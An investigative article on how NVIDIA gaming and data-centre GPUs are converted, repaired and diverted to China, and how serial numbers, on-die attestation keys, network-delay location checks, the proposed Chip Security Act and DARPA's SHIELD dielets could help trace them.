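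Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware reviewer first released as a video that August, contains the fullest record of a conversion. At a repair shop in Zhengzhou, the crew filmed staff turning a 24 GB RTX 4090 into a 48 GB one in about two hours. The staff put their success rate at 99 per cent and said that customers who want the cards for AI order 10 or 20 at a time.

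By then the RTX 5090 had its own production lines. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* relies on a video by Ajian Talk on the Chinese site Bilibili. The video shows a Shenzhen company, "CT", testing retail cards, removing their processors and memory, and mounting the parts on thin boards with the help of automated equipment. The company then tests each finished card for 24 hours. TechRadar covers the same operation, also from a Bilibili video, so its article is not independent confirmation.

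In 2026 the converted cards were an ordinary online product. Tom's Hardware found a blower RTX 5090 on the shopping site Taobao in January for 29,000 yuan (about $4,156). In September, a Shenzhen manufacturer was offering one with 96 GB of memory, three times the normal amount, for $3,888, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. The listing is hard to believe. It names a type of memory chip that holds at most 2 GB, and a two-sided board for this processor has room for 32 chips, for a maximum of 64 GB. The seller may have filled in the form carelessly, but the listing alone doesn't prove that the card exists.

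Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes a video that surfaced in October 2026, showing factory lines that convert brand-new cards, including Founders Editions. The Hong Kong outlet HKEPC shared the footage on X after someone took down the original, according to *Leaked Video Shows How Chinese Factories Are Stripping RTX 5090 GPUs* on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. The converted cards apparently keep the standard 32 GB of memory, according to *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) ("Here's where (almost) all the GeForce RTX 5090s go").

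### How many cards, and were they smuggled?

Nobody outside the trade seems to know how many cards the workshops have converted. The Russian article reports "hundreds" of accelerators in the October footage, some in pieces and some under test. Tom's Hardware writes that factories are "probably" converting thousands a day, but gives no source. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year, and nothing in the video supports a figure that high.

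Tom's Hardware also connects the conversions to the shortage of RTX 5090s in American shops. The shortage is weak evidence of how many cards are being converted, because it can have other causes. The same article, for example, says NVIDIA has reportedly stopped making the card. NVIDIA denies this but admits to supply constraints, according to Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* ("Thousands of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards, dismantled in factories in China"). Playtech adds that nobody has independently verified the footage in full, and that the number of cards, their origin and their destination are unknown.

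A converted card in China was not necessarily smuggled. The factory in the 2023 report had reportedly received its RTX 4090s before the American restriction took effect. If so, they were legal imports, and the word "sidestepping" in the headline is rather misleading.

The RTX 5090 is harder to explain innocently, since the United States has restricted the full version from the start. But even these cards may not have crossed a border illegally, because much graphics card assembly takes place in China. Traders told Gamers Nexus that local factories supply RTX 5090s, and the crew's factory contacts described loose oversight of rejected parts. Secretly diverting a card from a factory would break American rules just as smuggling would, but no foreign shop or customs office would have a record of the card.

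Some cards come from abroad. One man told Gamers Nexus that he drives around the western United States buying used RTX 4090s for $2,000 each and then finds ways to get them to China. He prefers them to the RTX 5090 because workshops can turn them into 48 GB models, so the conversion trade is a cause of his smuggling. None of the factory videos shows what proportion of the cards came this way.

### What survives the move

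The transplant separates parts that an investigator would normally find together. The table shows where they end up.

| Part | After the conversion | Possible use in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Retail carton | The workshop discards it and repacks the card | None |
| Original cooler | Scrap or resale | Brand and model of the old card |
| Original board with its serial number | Scrap or resale | Card maker, then its customer |
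| Die and package, with their markings | On the new board | Processor model, perhaps the batch or unit |
| Original memory chips | Usually on the new board | Memory maker and batch |
| New board and stickers | Added by the workshop | The workshop or its supplier |

The board's serial number, the most useful identifier for a trace, may still exist on the old board. Tom's Hardware reported in 2023 that factories were selling bare RTX 4090 boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. If the boards still have their serial number stickers, a lookup would return the true history of a card whose processor is now somewhere else. A forger could use such a board to make a fake RTX 4090 more convincing.

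Investigators could also buy a few dozen of the discarded boards from one workshop and ask the card makers where they had shipped each one. This might identify the workshop's suppliers without anyone having to find a converted card, though it wouldn't show which data centre had bought the processors.

Tracing from the processor would be harder, even if the die has a fused identifier that an investigator can read. According to Gamers Nexus, NVIDIA tracks its sales of processors to card makers but does not necessarily track the finished cards. Its records might identify only the card maker, such as Gigabyte. The investigator could then go further only if Gigabyte had recorded which processor it soldered to which board, and it is unclear from the reports whether card makers do this.

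The memory chips have their own top markings. A card factory told Gamers Nexus that the memory often arrives packaged with the processor, so a lot code on a memory chip might lead to the same card maker as the processor. But half of the 24 chips on a 48 GB card were not on the original, so an investigator who picked one at random would have a 50 per cent chance of tracing the wrong source. VIK-on took his extra chips from broken cards, and the Zhengzhou shop bought new ones from a Chinese retailer.

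The workshop may also add its own identifiers. 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPUs with blower-style coolers appear in China* describes leaked photographs of a blower card with a serial number sticker that reads "RTX5090 32G D7 Turbo". The workshop probably assigned the number itself, so NVIDIA would presumably have no record of it. But if investigators found cards in several places with the same style of sticker and closely spaced numbers, they could reasonably suspect that one workshop had made them.

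Moving a graphics processor to a new board can also separate it from marks left by repair shops. The RTX 4090 that Gamers Nexus watched in Zhengzhou had a record of six repairs written on its old board, and that record did not move with the processor.

### What the firmware reports

A converted card has to start up and identify itself well enough for ordinary software to use it. Windows recognised My Computer's 48 GB card, and the card ran with NVIDIA's standard GeForce drivers.

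According to Tom's Hardware's article on the kit, each graphics card has a "unique GPU device ID", and the firmware checks at start-up whether this matches the ID in the chip. If "unique" meant one number per card, this would be very important for tracing, because every transplanted processor would still have a unit identifier and the card would not work without it.

The number is almost certainly a model number. "Device ID" normally means a 16-bit code that an operating system reads to choose the right driver. Such a code has only 65,536 possible values to cover all of a company's products, so NVIDIA couldn't use it to number individual cards. The modder VIK-on also loaded a leaked firmware file that was already circulating, and a shared file would not work if it had to match a number unique to each chip. The check probably stops firmware for one model from running on another model's processor.

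So the device ID would show an investigator that a processor belongs in an RTX 4090, but not which RTX 4090 it came from.

Of the unit identifiers that nvidia-smi can report, the board serial number should stay with the old board unless the workshop copies it to the new one. The UUID and the "Per Device Identifier" may well move with the processor, but none of the reports on converted cards gives these values. Someone could easily check by running nvidia-smi before and after a conversion and comparing the output. The Zhengzhou shop tested its card before and after the conversion with a camera crew in the room, but the published video doesn't report the identifiers.

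If a workshop copied all the stored data from one card onto a hundred others, all the cards could report the same board serial number, but nobody has documented this in converted cards.

The amount of memory can reveal a conversion without any serial number, because NVIDIA never sold an RTX 4090 with 48 GB. Checking memory doesn't help with a converted RTX 5090 that still has its standard 32 GB. An inspector would have to open the server and look at the card, which is easy to recognise as converted if its board and cooler match no model from NVIDIA or its partners.

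Checking whether the firmware is genuine may not help either. My Computer says that modders use internal NVIDIA tools, stolen by hackers, to change a card's memory settings without breaking the firmware's checksums or digital signatures. The claim comes from a YouTuber rather than a security laboratory. If it is right, the firmware would pass a signature check even after someone had changed what it reports.

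### Repair and salvage of data-centre processors

The concern extends beyond gaming cards to data-centre models such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which are the most capable AI processors. Reports about these models tend to confuse repair, salvage and board transplants. Repair fixes a fault and returns the processor to its owner, usually on the same board. Salvage takes usable parts from a broken or rejected board. The Zhengzhou job was both salvage and a transplant, because the staff moved a good processor off a board they expected to fail again.

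There is good evidence that small Chinese companies repair banned NVIDIA AI chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, says around a dozen offer the service. One Shenzhen firm told Reuters it repairs up to 500 chips a month, and another said up to 200. Both mostly work on H100s. Their services include testing, fixing fans, finding faults in boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per processor.

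The firms reported these figures themselves, but the figures are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement to Reuters that using restricted products without its support is a "nonstarter". They also suggest that China has a large stock of H100s. Nearly all of these must have arrived despite the rules, since the United States banned sales to China before the H100 launched. The A100, however, was on sale for more than two years before the ban, so a repaired A100 may have been bought legally.

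Repair hinders tracing much less than a transplant does, because the board usually keeps its serial number. But independent repair also prevents NVIDIA from seeing that number. Outside China, the owner of a faulty processor under warranty normally sends it to NVIDIA for replacement, and NVIDIA can compare the serial number with its sales records. NVIDIA can't legally service restricted products in China, so the owner goes to an independent shop, which has no such records and little reason to ask where the processor came from.

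There is less evidence for transplants. Gamers Nexus writes that repair shops "salvage valuable silicon components from dead PCBs of banned GPUs". Its crew filmed the conversion of an RTX 4090, which is also a restricted card, so "banned GPUs" may not refer to the A100 and H100.

The best candidate for a graphics processor moved to a new board is an A100 belonging to Vinci Chow, a professor in Hong Kong. NVIDIA sells the A100 as an SXM module, which plugs into a server's baseboard, and as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary expansion slot. Chow showed Gamers Nexus two A100s that looked like the same PCIe card. He said that one had started as an SXM module and that software still reported it as SXM.

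Someone could have put the whole module on an adapter inside a PCIe casing, in which case the original module and its serial number might both still be there. But the processor may instead have been moved to a PCIe-type board, though only a teardown could confirm it. Chow said that one of the three NVLink connections, which join GPUs directly to each other, had failed on one of his modified A100s. NVIDIA's own PCIe version also has three NVLink connectors, and a simple adapter probably wouldn't provide them.

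Chow guessed that the processor had failed a quality check and that somebody had assembled the card from spare parts. A factory source separately told Gamers Nexus that NVIDIA's rejects sometimes stay in China, where people keep the processor and memory and scrap the rest. If Chow's guess is right, there may be no first buyer for a trace to find, and NVIDIA's records might list the processor as scrap.

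His A100 also suggests a simple test for inspectors. If a card looks like a PCIe model but reports itself as an SXM module, someone has probably rebuilt it, even if every sticker looks right.

I have found no comparable published example for the H100.

### Why an H100 is harder to move than an RTX 4090

The biggest physical difference between a gaming card and an A100 or H100 is where the memory sits. On a gaming card, the memory chips are on the board around the processor, so a new board can hold more of them. On an A100 or H100, the memory is inside the same package as the processor. Moving the package moves the memory with it, which saves some work, but a new board can't add more. If the memory in the package fails, a shop can't simply replace a chip as it would on an RTX 4090.

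The packages are also large and hard to heat evenly, so they can warp when they are removed and reattached. A mistake costs far more than it would with a gaming card.

The workshop then needs a new board. Many companies design boards for gaming cards, and the Zhengzhou staff said blank RTX 4090 boards from Chinese suppliers are common. But the manufacturers that build NVIDIA's server products are fairly tightly controlled, according to Gamers Nexus. An SXM board must also match the baseboard's connectors and carry very fast links to the other processors. The PCIe version of the A100 is easier to rebuild because it works in an ordinary slot.

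Owners of data-centre processors also have less to gain from a transplant, because the processors already fit into servers. The owner of a working H100 has little reason to risk one. Transplants make most sense when the original board is dead or when the buyer wants to use an SXM processor in an ordinary computer, as with Chow's A100.

### Do the workshops mean to hide anything?

Money and space are enough to explain why workshops convert gaming cards. Up to eight of CT's thin cards fit in one server, and extra memory lets a card run larger AI models. By Tom's Hardware's figures, an RTX 4090 bought at its original price of $1,599 and converted would be worth about $1,290 more than the total cost. The workshop would have good reason to convert cards even if it recorded every serial number.

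Sellers also modify cards they have no need to hide. Tom's Hardware lists a 48 GB version of the RTX 3090, which the United States does not restrict. In January 2026, Taobao sellers were offering blower versions of the RTX 5080, 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti, all less powerful than the restricted models. A Chinese technician said in December 2025 that 32 GB versions of the RTX 5080 already existed (Maruccia, *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*). Some of these cards may not have needed their processors moved to new boards, but they show that buyers pay for the blower shape and extra memory whether or not a card is restricted.

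The timing also suggests that concealment isn't the main aim. Most of the documented conversions take place in China, after the cards have passed any border where an American rule might stop them. Converting the cards there doesn't help get them into the country, although TechRadar writes that the technicians are "bypassing export restrictions in the process". Chinese law doesn't forbid buying or selling the cards, so Chinese data centres don't need to hide them from local inspectors.

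A transplant that removes a card's original serial number could still protect the supplier, even if nobody planned it that way. If an RTX 5090 later turned up in a military laboratory, that number might lead investigators to a dealer in Taiwan or a factory in Guangdong. Some smugglers also lose identifiers for practical reasons. Gamers Nexus understands that some people in the United States remove the coolers before shipping cards to China, because coolers are heavy and cheap to replace there.

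A few details do look like concealment. ITC.ua describes photographs of blower RTX 5090s in boxes marked as RTX 4090s or RTX 4070s, "presumably to disguise" the contents. That may be right, but the RTX 4090 is also restricted, so its box would be an odd disguise, and the workshop may have been using up old boxes. The cards in the photographs had labels showing the real model. TechPowerUp reports that the pictures came from Goofish, a second-hand trading site, where a seller would want buyers to know what the cards were.

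The removal of the October 2026 video is just as ambiguous, because a factory might want to hide restricted cards from American investigators or hide its production line from competitors.

A conversion with no practical benefit, such as moving a processor to a board of the same size with the same memory and cooler, would be better evidence of intent. Messages telling workers to remove serial numbers would be stronger still, like those in the SANDKYAN group chat, where someone asked for labels big enough to cover the barcode. It would also be suspicious if a workshop polished the markings off the processors, charged extra for cards without a history, or did the work in a transit country before the cards reached China.

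The simplest check may be whether the old boards still have their serial number stickers. A workshop that only wants thinner cards has no reason to peel the stickers off boards it is about to sell for $50. If they are consistently missing from one workshop's boards but present on another's, the first workshop is probably trying to hide something.

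## Identity built into AI processors

When a workshop moves a graphics processor to a new board, the old board's serial number stays behind, but any identifier inside the silicon moves with the processor. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide from the security software company Edgeless Systems, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the fuses of every H100, one of its recent data-centre processors, during production. An inspector can test for this key instead of relying on a sticker, and the test would expose a simple dummy server. It would not show where a genuine processor is or who owns it.

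### Board memory, fused numbers and secret keys

The serial number and part number in the board's InfoROM are the easiest internal identifiers to change. The InfoROM also holds data that changes during use, such as error counts, so at least part of it is rewritable. NVIDIA may well protect the serial number, but the protection would have to withstand someone who owns the board and can attach equipment to the memory chip.

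A fused number is harder to change because it is stored in tiny fuses that new software can't reset. But anyone who can read the number can also copy it onto a sticker or write a program that displays it on another machine. An inspector who queries a server for a fused number has to trust the software that reports it.

A secret key avoids this problem because the processor never reveals it. The processor uses the key to sign data, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the secret key from the public one. NVIDIA issues a certificate for each H100's public key, according to Edgeless Systems. The certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a processor NVIDIA made. (A chip can also derive its identity from small variations in manufacturing instead of storing a key.)

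| Identifier | Where it is | After relabelling | After a board transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number on a sticker | Outside of the board or server | Missing or covered | Stays with the old board or server |
| Serial number in the InfoROM | Memory on the board | Survives | Stays with the old board, unless the workshop copies it |
| UUID | Not public | Survives | Probably moves with the processor |
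| Fused number | Die | Survives | Moves with the processor |
| Secret key | Die | Survives | Moves with the processor |

The last column is inferred from where each identifier is stored, since nobody seems to have published readings from an H100 before and after a transplant. The inference is strong for the secret key, because a workshop can't move a die without its fuses.

NVIDIA says it has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, but it added an on-die root of trust, the protected hardware on which the other checks depend, only with Hopper, the H100's generation. The A100 is one generation older, so it probably can't prove its identity in the same way. In the SANDKYAN case, the 91 H200 baseboards could probably have passed an identity check even with every label missing. For the 23 unidentified boards, probably A100s, the agents would have had to rely on stored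 numbers.

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* cover the H100, H200 and B200, as well as the H20 and H800, which are reduced versions for the Chinese market. NVIDIA has therefore probably sold processors with built-in identity keys legally to Chinese customers.

Gaming cards, by contrast, may not report a serial number to software at all. A user in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, looked through nvidia-smi outputs posted online and observed that they always gave "N/A" as the serial number of a GeForce card. If this informal observation holds for the converted RTX 4090s, software can't read a board serial number from them even before the conversion.

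### How attestation works

NVIDIA built attestation for cloud customers, not for export investigators. It is part of confidential computing, a set of features that lets a customer process data on a rented GPU without letting the data centre's staff read it. Attestation gives the customer evidence, before they send any data, that the GPU is genuine and runs unmodified firmware. An ordinary GPU server may need different settings, or different hardware around the GPU, before it can provide that evidence.

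An investigator could use the same check for a trace:

1. The inspector's computer picks a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the server.
2. The processor adds measurements of its firmware, signs the whole message with its secret key and returns the signed report.
3. The inspector's computer checks the signature with the public key in the processor's certificate. It also checks that NVIDIA issued the certificate and has not revoked it.
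4. The inspector looks up the key in a record that links it to a particular processor and its buyer.

In symbols, let c be the challenge, m the measurements, k the secret key and K the public key. The processor calculates a signature

s = Sign(k, c, m),

and the inspector accepts it only if Verify(K, c, m, s) returns "valid".

The challenge has to be new each time, or a cheat could record one correct answer and replay it for years. A 128-bit challenge has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so someone who had recorded a billion old answers would have roughly one chance in 3 × 10²⁹ of having the right one.

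NVIDIA already runs a service for the third step. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, the service takes the processor's report, fetches reference values for approved firmware, validates the signatures and returns a signed result. NVIDIA also has a public web service for its device certificates.

Their description of the service omits the fourth step, which matters most for a trace. A cloud customer only needs to know that the GPU is a genuine H100 with approved firmware. An investigator also needs to know which H100 it is and who bought it, which requires sales records.

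Outsiders cannot easily check what happens inside the processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the attestation process from scattered sources, because public specifications are lacking.

### Copied stickers and edited serial numbers

A dummy server with a real server's sticker passes a database check, but it can't sign a challenge because it doesn't have the real processor's key. Downloading that processor's certificate wouldn't help the forger, since a certificate can only be used to check signatures, not to make them.

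An edited serial number is slightly harder to catch. If someone copies processor A's serial number into the memory of processor B's board and puts A's sticker on the outside, the sticker will match the number the software reports. B still signs with its own key, so its signature fails if the inspector checks it with A's public key. But B will pass if the inspector accepts whatever certificate the server supplies, because the server can supply B's. The inspector has to compare B's key with the one the maker recorded for A.

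Keys also stop a host from passing off one unit as several. If the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit were supposed to contain eight GPUs each, an inspector should have been able to collect 16,856 different keys. If the host had moved a few working servers from room to room, the inspector would have collected the same keys again.

Researchers have published attacks that defeat attestation on several kinds of processor. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of identity, but it is not conclusive when the holder has the skill and physical access to attack the hardware.

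### Why a valid answer doesn't prove location or ownership

A dummy server with a hidden network connection could forward the inspector's challenge to the real server in China. The real processor would sign it and the dummy would pass the answer back, so the signature, certificate and record would all be correct.

Confidential computing does not need to prevent relaying, because its customers want to check GPUs remotely. Intel, which runs its own checking service, says the server can be local or remote. An inspector at the server can make relaying much harder by disconnecting every network cable and collecting the signed report on trusted equipment. The report can be checked later elsewhere if the inspector keeps the challenge.

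A processor's key stays the same when someone sells, leases or steals the processor, so checking the key identifies the current holder only if the record is up to date. Even then, the check doesn't identify the user. A Chinese company could rent the processor over the internet while it stays in the data centre listed in the record.

### What the check requires

Checking a processor's built-in identity first requires that the processor work. Intel says that the GPU's driver has to be running on the same server as the GPU, so an investigator who finds a loose H100 needs a suitable board and server before querying it. A dead H100 can't be queried at all. The secret key can't be read from a photograph, unlike a legible top marking, which Conflict Armament Research can use to trace a chip from a wrecked drone.

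The investigator also needs access to the machine. American officials can't walk into a Chinese data centre and connect a laptop, and the owner can block any messages the server sends to an outside service. Attestation is therefore more useful for auditing the declared buyer, who has agreed to inspections, than for finding processors that have already disappeared.

NVIDIA also has to cooperate by keeping its certificate services running and searching its records on request. Those records might identify only the next company, such as Super Micro, which would then have to search its own. Repairs complicate the records further, because replacing a faulty GPU changes the keys that an honest owner's server should produce.

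A holder who doesn't want to be found can refuse the check or destroy the processor. Destroying it is expensive, since each GPU on a full baseboard cost about $23,000 at the price of Alan Hao Hsu's order in the SANDKYAN case. A holder in China can refuse without penalty, but a declared buyer who refuses an agreed audit gives officials a good reason to stop further sales.

Missing answers from a few processors are harder to interpret. If 2 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 GPUs is normally out of service, about 200 will fail to answer, and a diverter could hide 50 diverted ones among them. The inspector would have to see the unresponsive processors in person, or query the fleet again a few weeks later and look for keys that have not reappeared.

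### Registries of chips and owners

Several proposals for controlling AI depend on knowing where each processor is. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to verify that AI training follows agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips, and the owner would have to show that the snapshots came from permitted training runs.

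Shavit's scheme also requires governments to monitor the supply of chips, because an owner could do the forbidden training on a secret stock. If an inspector selects a chip from the registry and the owner can substitute one with a harmless history, the inspection reveals little about how the selected chip was used. The scheme therefore needs an identifier that a sticker or a board transplant can't transfer to another chip, and a device key would work well.

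The Chip Security Act, an American bill, contains a more recent proposal. Bill Huizenga, the Republican congressman who introduced the bill in the House, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end-user of each covered chip, and require designers, manufacturers, sellers, distributors and exporters to supply the information. This central record would replace "one step up, one step down" record-keeping.

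The amendment permits this registry but doesn't require it, and its provision on the record doesn't specify which identifier to use. The labels allegedly put on Super Micro's dummy servers would have passed a check against a registry of sticker numbers. A registry of the processors' public keys would be much harder to defeat, but NVIDIA and the server makers would have to link each key to a sale before the goods shipped.

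Huizenga's text would apply the new requirements when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. Processors that have already reached China would enter the registry only if somebody reported them.

### Estimating location from network delay

A server at a known place, called a landmark, can limit how far away a processor is by timing its reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so the distance in kilometres can be no more than

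d = 100 × t,

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A reply to a landmark in Singapore after 12 milliseconds must have come from within 1,200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would need about 17.

The holder can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the processor is near the landmark. A slow reply might only mean a bad connection. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 330 kilometres from Nanning in southern China, a difference of 3.3 milliseconds in reply time.

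The processor has to sign the reply with its own key, or any cheap computer near the landmark could reply in its place. The distance estimate has to allow for the time signing takes. If that time varies unpredictably by 10 milliseconds, the estimate is uncertain by 1,000 kilometres.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, as a program that customers install themselves and that estimates the GPUs' location from GPU data and network delays. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) describes that location as approximate. It is not clear from NVIDIA's announcement whether each processor signs the timing messages with its fused key. If it doesn't, a customer who controls the server might be able to send false data from somewhere else.

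Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary product in December 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that by November 2026, NVIDIA was requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their processors for audits by BIS, the export control bureau. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

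NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but not what share of its exports this is. That many GPUs would fill 12,500 eight-GPU servers, about six times the number in the Super Micro audit. Most of them probably belong to customers who chose to enrol, which smugglers are unlikely to do. The new requirement could reach less willing customers. However, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for those who don't comply.

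The software could be useful in disputes like the one over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". Signed answers from every GPU, with reply times too short for the GPUs to be in China, would be much more convincing than a count, which Super Micro's staff also had.

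### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by 11 November it was also in the Senate's version of the defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act.

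According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the Act in the final defence bill on 3 December. Her account relies on unnamed sources, who said negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, still had to vote on the whole package.

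Huizenga's June text of the Act requires a "chip security mechanism". Location checks through a landmark server would satisfy this, but so would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, or periodic "attestations". In this bill, attestations are statements by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, not signatures from the chips themselves. News reports sometimes make the Act sound stricter than it is. For example, Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) write in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that it would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors.

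Earlier drafts seem to have been stricter. AGORA's *Chip Security Act*, a machine-written summary of the 2025 version, describes location verification as a condition of export.

Under the bill's June text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue final rules. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027. The department could then make exporters report chips that failed a check or showed signs of tampering.

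The June text doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" that disables a chip remotely, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. So the first location checks would probably have to use the keys and firmware that processors already have. The text also doesn't direct the department to cover products that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres. That could leave out the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, even though Chinese workshops convert them for AI servers.

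The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would create work for ten full-time employees and cost a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten people could review data from many sites, but they couldn't regularly inspect data centres around the world, so most of the checking would fall to companies. CBO also expects the cost of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year, its threshold for a costly private-sector mandate. It does not count the cost of the security mechanisms, because it treats them as conditions of an export licence.

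### Objections from makers, China and critics of the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, replied that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. He admitted that they had never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

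Foster's story matters less now that NVIDIA advertises a product that verifies identity and location. Anyone who requires foreign customers to use such checks will find it hard to argue that they are infeasible. But the association may still be right that the checks are untested against someone determined to cheat. A tool that works when a customer installs it properly could fail if the customer blocks it, falsifies its data or relays its messages.

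NVIDIA also argues that remote controls would make its products less secure. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes its position that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (hidden ways into a system), since hackers could use them. This is a good argument against a kill switch, but a much weaker one against attestation, which only requires a processor to sign a message and gives the inspector no control over it. The Act's sponsors appear to have accepted this distinction, since the June text does not direct officials to require kill switches and requires them to assess new vulnerabilities.

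Chinese officials have warned NVIDIA against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. NVIDIA sells some processors in China legally, so an American official couldn't dismiss the warning entirely by replying that China has no right to object to checks on processors it wasn't supposed to receive. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that an American company's location software might collect more than the company discloses, or that a later update might add a new control.

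NVIDIA could address some of these concerns by publishing how its attestation hardware and firmware work, so independent researchers could check what a chip sends and whether anyone can control it remotely. Without public specifications, foreign customers mostly have to trust what NVIDIA tells them.

Some critics think the Act requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the point. The alleged sticker swap took place the day before an inspection that those involved evidently knew about. If the Commerce Department accepts scheduled inventories of serial number stickers as a security mechanism, the same kind of swap could satisfy the new law. Requiring inspectors to check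 the keys of randomly chosen processors, with the network disconnected, would close most of that gap without changing the H100's hardware.

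## Physical fingerprints and tamper-evident tags

An inspector cannot use a processor's built-in key if the processor no longer works. But a package or board also has physical features that could identify it, such as the random texture of its surface, and a maker can attach a tag that is hard to move or copy. An inspector has to measure these identifiers instead of reading them. Few have been used outside the laboratory, and none can link hardware to a sale unless somebody recorded the identifier before the hardware disappeared.

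### DARPA's SHIELD dielet

In February 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked companies to design a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres on each side (about the width of a human hair) that could sit inside another chip's package. It called the programme SHIELD, short for Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense. According to DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), the dielet had to cost less than a cent, contain a full encryption engine and sensors that detect tampering, and have no electrical connection to the chip it protected.

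To check a part, an inspector holds a probe close to it, and the probe powers the dielet by radio. A device such as a phone sends the dielet's serial number to a server, which returns a challenge. The dielet sends back an encrypted answer and its sensor readings. This resembles attestation on an H100, but it works even if the host chip is dead or isn't attached to a board.

In January 2015 DARPA awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015). Scientific American puts the whole programme at $50 million over four years.

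*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) describes a working dielet that SRI built, a chip 30 micrometres thick with its own 256-bit secret key. The manufacturer programs the key into the dielet's memory and registers it with the server. SRI placed a dielet in a small well in the package of a Xilinx FPGA, and a complete check took one or two seconds.

DARPA also wanted the dielet to have unpowered sensors that would record attempts to desolder, open or image the part. It had to be fragile enough to break if someone tried to move it to another package. Freifeld and Chaparala describe Draper's work on this "engineered fragility" in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*. These claims come from the dielet's designers, so they are weaker evidence than a test by someone trying to defeat it.

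Desoldering is hard to detect because a factory normally solders a chip to its board after the dielet is in place, and this legitimate soldering also heats the dielet. The factory could scan the part again after soldering to give the server a record of the expected sensor readings.

A false top marking wouldn't change how the dielet responds to a scan, so a scan would expose a remarked chip. If the chip were moved to another board, the dielet would move with the package and might record the heat. But a diverter who only wanted to protect a supplier could crush the dielet or drill it out, leaving the investigator with no number to look up.

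DARPA promised that its dielet would give "100 percent assurance" against six common frauds, including used parts sold as new and false date codes. The six do not include selling a genuine, unaltered chip to a forbidden buyer, and such a chip would pass the check. The dielet would help in that case only if an investigator got hold of the chip, scanned it and found a sales record for its serial number.

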